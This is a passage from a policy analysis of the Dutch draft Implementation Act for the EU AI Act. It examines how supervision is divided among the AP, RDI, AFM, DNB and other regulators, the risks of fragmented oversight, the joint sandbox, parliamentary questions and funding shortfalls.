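Under Article 5.4 the RDI and the AP could organise meetings, propose common interpretations and lend expertise to other authorities. The article gives them no power to issue instructions. They could not order the AFM to follow their interpretation of "high-risk", take over an investigation or decide which of two authorities should act first.

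Chapter 5 omits the RDI's proposed power over cross-domain cases. If the factory machine made food unsafe, the NLA and the NVWA would have to decide between themselves who acts, although the RDI could bring them together and supply technical knowledge. A likely reason is that the cabinet wants only one supervisor for each product, and the proposed power could have made the RDI a second one.

Chapter 5 also contains no procedure for disputes. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), members of the JA21 party asked how the cabinet would settle them. If a dispute involves only inspectorates such as the NLA and the NVWA, the responsible ministers could in practice decide it together. The AP, the AFM and DNB are independent of ministers in individual cases, so a dispute involving one of them would need a voluntary solution.

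Ministers would have some influence over how the AP, AFM and DNB cooperate. Article 6.2 would allow the Minister of Economic Affairs, after consulting the justice minister, to adopt policy rules on how the AP applies Chapters 4 and 5. Article 6.3 would give the finance minister a similar power over the AFM and DNB, with the agreement of the Minister of Economic Affairs. An authority must normally follow such rules, so a rule could, for example, require early notice of planned measures. It could not decide an individual case, because policy rules are general.

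This also affects the balance between the two coordinators. The minister, who is the AP's partner in the coordination protocol, could set policy rules for the AP's coordination, but the AP would have no such power over the RDI. The draft exempts the AP's supervision of high-risk AI in areas such as law enforcement and migration from these rules, which protects the AP's independence where the AI Act's independence requirements are strictest.

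### The AFM's objections on secrecy and publication

The AFM considered cooperation essential to its new task. It expected to need an additional protocol with DNB and probably others with the AP, the RDI and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. But it had three objections to the bill's rules on information.

The AFM's first point was about secrecy. According to the AFM, the explanatory memorandum to the draft assumes that the general secrecy rule in the General Administrative Law Act applies, which allows disclosure when a body's task makes it necessary. The AFM wanted the stricter rules in the Financial Supervision Act (Wet op het financieel toezicht) to apply to AI supervision in the financial markets. It argued that a regulator can collect confidential information properly only if firms can trust it with that information.

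Banks have a similar concern. The NVB warned that information about their systems for detecting money laundering is extremely sensitive. If it became public after an exchange between regulators, criminals could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection.

The AFM also wanted to use what it learns under the AI Act for its other tasks. An inspection of a lender's credit-scoring model could show that the lender gives customers loans they cannot afford. The AFM already supervises responsible lending and would want to act on that evidence without collecting it again. Articles 5.1 and 5.2 regulate the transfer of information to other authorities but do not clearly settle whether an authority may reuse information internally. The AFM also asked to be able to share confidential information with regulators elsewhere in Europe and in other countries, under conditions still to be set.

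These wishes are compatible, since the AFM wants strict secrecy towards outsiders and wide use of information within financial supervision, but they could make cooperation with the AP harder. If the stricter regime had no exception for AI Act authorities, the AFM might have to withhold a file that Article 5.1 would otherwise let it share. If it did share the file, the AP might hold it under the looser general rule. The bill would have to allow the AFM to share such information and require the recipient to protect it equally well.

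The AFM's third objection was that the bill gives it no power to publish warnings, measures or sanctions, although it reads Article 99 of the AI Act as leaving room for national law to allow this. If a lender hid that its chatbot was a machine and the chatbot also gave misleading information about a loan, the AFM could publish a fine for the misleading information under financial law but not a fine for breaching the AI Act. In the AFM's experience, publication contributes strongly to effective supervision. This objection is easier to address than the one about secrecy, because a publication power would not restrict cooperation with anyone. Chapter 3 also gives no publication power to the other authorities that would enforce the AI Act under it.

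### The joint sandbox

The regulatory sandbox would be an early practical test of this coordination. The cabinet has chosen a single sandbox for all sectors, in which regulators would give developers legal and technical advice on how to make a new AI system comply with the AI Act before it goes on the market. The sandbox would not provide computing infrastructure or data, and regulators could not suspend any rules for participants.

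Article 4.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* makes the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for setting up the sandbox. Each would handle the systems it would supervise once they were on the market. An authority could limit its places in a given period and refuse applications above that limit. If a developer wanted to reuse personal data under the AI Act's special rules for sandboxes, the AP would advise the responsible authority on whether the conditions were met.

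Some systems have more than one supervisor. Software that triages emergency patients could fall under the AP as an Annex III system and under the health care inspectorate, IGJ, as a medical device. Either authority could then admit the developer. It would first have to notify the other authorities but would not need their consent, and the article has no provision for what happens if they object.

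This makes admission quick, since a developer needs only one willing authority, but the decision can affect the other authorities. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a developer who keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines for breaching the Act. If the IGJ admitted the triage software and gave advice on fundamental rights that the AP considered wrong, the AP might be unable to fine the developer for following it. So the IGJ would have good reason to involve the AP from the start, although the draft requires only a notification.

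Article 4.1 allows the minister to later regulate the sandbox's admission criteria, procedures, fees and division of places. The regulation could name one authority to receive applications that others decide on, so developers would not have to work out which of the ten authorities to approach. The AFM could not yet estimate how much staff time the sandbox would take, because it did not know how many financial firms would apply or how the RDI and the AP would organise it. It was also unclear whether the AFM or a more central authority would have to approve plans for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

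## Would the arrangement prevent fragmented oversight?

Fragmented oversight can mean four problems. Regulators can interpret the same rule differently, so that one lender may keep a model that another has to withdraw. They can act on the same case and burden a company with duplicate questions or conflicting orders. They can also leave a case to each other, so that nobody acts. Finally, companies and citizens may not know which regulator to approach.

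A measure against one of these problems can make another worse. Giving two regulators power over the same system makes it less likely that neither acts, but more likely that both do. The Dutch plan does most to ensure that every rule has a supervisor. It does less to ensure that regulators interpret the rules the same way, and it often leaves open who leads when two regulators have authority over the same case.

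### The cabinet's case

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat presented familiar supervisors and a broad role for the AP as its main safeguards against fragmentation. It also expected the RDI and the AP to promote a uniform interpretation, help regulators share good practice and enable joint investigations.

The broad role of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) helps prevent gaps. A municipal chatbot, for example, may answer questions about school places, benefits and parking permits. If supervision of the transparency duties were divided in the same way as supervision of high-risk systems, several regulators could claim that chatbot, while a chatbot outside every high-risk area would need another supervisor. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) made this argument when they recommended a single authority for transparency outside the financial sector.

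Dealing with a familiar supervisor is a more limited advantage. Banks know DNB and the AFM, and lift manufacturers know the NLA. But an employer that knows the NLA from workplace inspections would answer to the AP for its hiring software. A company that sells AI for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices could face the AP, DNB, the AFM and the health care inspectorate.

As the single point of contact, the RDI could direct such a company to the right authority. The regulators had aimed to deal with the AI Act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to the organisations they supervise. Some complaints would have to go to the European Commission's AI Office, such as those from developers who build on a general-purpose model and want to complain about its provider. In 2024 the regulators did not know whether the Dutch contact point would need a separate legal basis to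 forward these complaints.

The cabinet also relies on the regulators' existing expertise, but the AFM reported that it could use almost none of its current methods of product supervision for high-risk credit models. It would have to learn how to judge bias tests and whether a model's decisions can be explained. The AI Act's rules are more detailed than the general standards in financial law, and approving test plans in advance would also be new to the AFM. Its existing expertise would still help, because it knows the lenders and their customers.

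The plan makes different interpretations of the high-risk requirements more likely, because each of the ten authorities would apply them to some group of systems. The AFM pointed out that some mortgage lenders have a DNB licence and others an AFM licence, so two supervisors would enforce the same rule on competing firms. If two lenders bought the same scoring model, and DNB accepted its bias tests while the AFM rejected them, only the lender under the AFM would have to change the model. European standards and Commission guidance should eventually make such disagreements less likely.

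### The questions from parliament

In 2026, five parties on the lower house's digital affairs committee sent the state secretary written questions about the plan. Their main questions on fragmentation, as published by the Tweede Kamer, are listed below with what the cabinet's April letter and the draft Act provide.

| Party | Question | What the letter and draft Act provide |
|---|---|---|
| VVD | Why spread supervision over ten authorities at all? | Links with existing expertise; the AI Act's default supervisors for products and finance |
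| CDA | How will the cabinet prevent gaps and overlap, and how will people know which regulator to approach? | One contact point; a later ministerial regulation on some of the boundaries |
| D66 | Can the AP and RDI draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervision agendas? | A general coordinating task, which leaves room for these but does not make them binding |
| PRO | Will the regulators consult each other regularly, and how often? | Compulsory cooperation agreements for some authorities, but no schedule for meetings |
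| JA21 | Who leads when powers overlap, and what can the AP and RDI use to compel coordination? | No general rule on who leads and no power to compel |

The state secretary's answers do not appear to be public. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* is meant to combine the questions with the answers, but in one version the date of the reply is blank.

The VVD complained that the cabinet had described its choice without justifying it. That is only partly fair, since the cabinet gave reasons for the AP's broad role and otherwise followed the AI Act's defaults. But it did not compare the costs of ten authorities with those of fewer.

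D66's proposal could work without new powers. The regulators have already produced the final advice together, and guidelines written the same way would probably carry weight with all of them. JA21's question is about cases where such cooperation is not enough. Regulators can agree on a division of tasks more easily than on an order against a particular company, especially if one of them has to give up a case or withdraw an earlier opinion.

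PRO was concerned that regulators might hesitate to act where their fields meet. It asked whether the regulators supported the proposal and where the cabinet had departed from their advice. Their support was not complete, since the AFM objected to the split with DNB. PRO also asked when the cabinet would evaluate the system and how it would collect reports of problems, which matters because some unclear boundaries may only become apparent in actual cases.

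D66 also asked whether differences between member states would confuse organisations that work across borders. Under the GDPR, a company active in several countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. The AI Act has no such one-stop shop, a problem that Sven Stevenson, the AP's director for coordination and supervision of AI and algorithms, discussed in an interview for *The Netherlands to take sector-by-sector approach to EU AI Act enforcement* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A developer could therefore meet a different interpretation in Belgium or Germany even if all ten Dutch authorities agreed on one. The European Commission is expected to mediate in conflicts between countries.

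### Hiring software that disadvantages women

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks CVs, and it consistently places women below men with similar experience.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) would have the main role and could use its AI Act powers against both the developer and the employer, but not before December 2027. It can already act under the GDPR, however, if the processing of personal data violates a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) gave the ban on discrimination as an example.

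The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could assess whether the employer discriminated and could request documentation about the software. But its opinions on discrimination complaints are not binding, so it could not force the employer to stop using the software. The NLA could act against the employer if using the software also broke labour law, but it could not order the developer to fix the software.

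If the AP found a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79 of the AI Act would oblige it to inform and cooperate with the Institute. The draft Implementation Act contains no similar duty towards the NLA as a labour regulator. The AP could share its findings with the NLA if a ministerial regulation allowed it, but it would not have to. An NLA inspector who came across the software during a workplace visit would not have to report it to the AP either. This is a weakness, because inspectors may see the tool in use before anyone complains.

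The AP would fairly clearly lead on the software itself, but it is less clear what would happen if the authorities reached different conclusions. The Institute could find that the employer discriminated, while the AP found that the developer had met all the requirements of the AI Act. Both could be right, since equal treatment law concerns how the employer treated applicants, and the developer's duties concern how it designed and tested the tool. No authority would have to give the employer a single answer on whether it could keep using the software.

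The AP could also run two separate investigations, one under the AI Act and one under the GDPR. The cabinet wants to keep these two kinds of supervision separate and equal in rank, and the CDA asked how that would work in practice. Separation keeps AI supervision from becoming a branch of privacy supervision, but the AP will have to coordinate the two internally.

A rejected applicant could complain to the AP about the software or to the Institute about discrimination. Complaining to the wrong one should do little harm, because Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to forward documents that clearly belong with another body.

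### A factory machine that makes food unsafe

The regulators give the example of a factory machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. It is uncertain even which regulator would lead, because the case concerns both the NLA and the NVWA.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur warned that the division between product regulators would not always be clear in individual cases, particularly for machines and protective equipment. Their list assigned only the formal power to decide, which went to the authority whose existing work came closest. The cabinet adopted the same division, so the NLA would be the formal supervisor of the factory machine.

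The uncertainty would probably not delay action on the food, because the NVWA could use its powers under food law. It could delay action on the machine. An authority would have to order the manufacturer to repair it and check whether the same model was failing in other factories. Both authorities would at least have the same legal basis, the Commodities Act.

The NLA might not hear about the failure in time. EU food law requires a company that has put unsafe food on the market to withdraw it and inform the food authority. The NVWA could treat the case as a hygiene problem and not discover that AI had caused it. Even if it did, the draft Implementation Act would allow but not require it to inform the NLA. Whether the manufacturer must also report the failure, and to whom, may depend on how the Commission adds the AI Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

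Several authorities are likely to act in the hiring case, but here the risk is that neither the NLA nor the NVWA would act. The NLA could see the incident as a food problem, while the NVWA could see it as a machine problem. The RDI could not take over the case, but a short rule in the cooperation protocol could remove much of the risk. For example, the authority that first receives a report could remain responsible until another confirms that it has taken over.

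### Money and staff

Even a clear division of tasks leaves gaps in oversight if the responsible authority has too few staff. Coordination also takes staff time, so short-staffed authorities may cut back on it first.

The AFM has the most detailed figures. Its cost framework for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts for the AI Act, which it now considers too few. It has licensed about 6,600 firms and would also supervise transparency and certain prohibitions at some 340 firms licensed by DNB, so each post would cover more than 1,700 firms.

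The ratio overstates the workload. About 6,300 of the AFM's licence holders are advisers and intermediaries, and most of them probably do not develop or run credit-scoring models. The AFM also does not know exactly how many firms use AI in ways the Act covers. It based its higher estimate on an exploratory study and a few detailed examinations of AI at financial firms. It could not yet say how many posts it would need or what the IT for incident reports would cost.

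The AFM expects to absorb the extra posts within its current framework. If it cannot, it will discuss a solution with the finance ministry and would first consider using its reserve for unforeseen costs. It plans to start evaluating staffing and IT costs in the third quarter of 2027, before it has supervised any credit models under the high-risk rules, and to use the results for the framework that begins in 2029.

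The AP's position looks more difficult. Its 2027 budget is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). The cut is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but further cuts from 2028 are due to reduce the budget to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. It already has difficulty handling privacy complaints on time.

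These amounts cover all of the AP's work, so they do not show how much it needs for the AI Act. An authority also has an interest in asking for a large budget. The cabinet has made full funding a condition for the bill, which could mean extra money for the AP. Still, the planned budget shrinks in the years when the AP would take on the prohibitions, most of the high-risk uses and half of the coordination. The AFM noted that its preparations partly depend on how much work the AP and the RDI can put into cooperation and the sandbox, so a shortage at the AP would also affect other regulators.

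In 2024, the product regulators, including the RDI and the NLA, could not tell how many companies each of them would supervise, because product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies they cover. They advised that authorities should take on new tasks only if they had enough money and staff. They wanted the same condition to apply to sectoral regulators without powers under the AI Act, such as the education inspectorate, because the AP would depend on those regulators' knowledge.

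The cabinet's April letter left open whether it would provide extra money or ask authorities to change priorities within their existing budgets. PRO expected the new supervision to cost considerably more and thought that, without extra money, the AP would have to choose between its tasks. D66 asked whether the authorities had enough technical expertise and whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision should not suffer. JA21 pointed out that AI specialists are scarce, so money alone may not fill the posts quickly.

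The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources. The November motion about the funding missing from 2028 onward, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), referred to that duty. The rules for hiring software and credit scoring begin to apply only a month before 2028. Without new funding, the AP could then have clear legal responsibility for the CV-screening tool but too few investigators to examine it.
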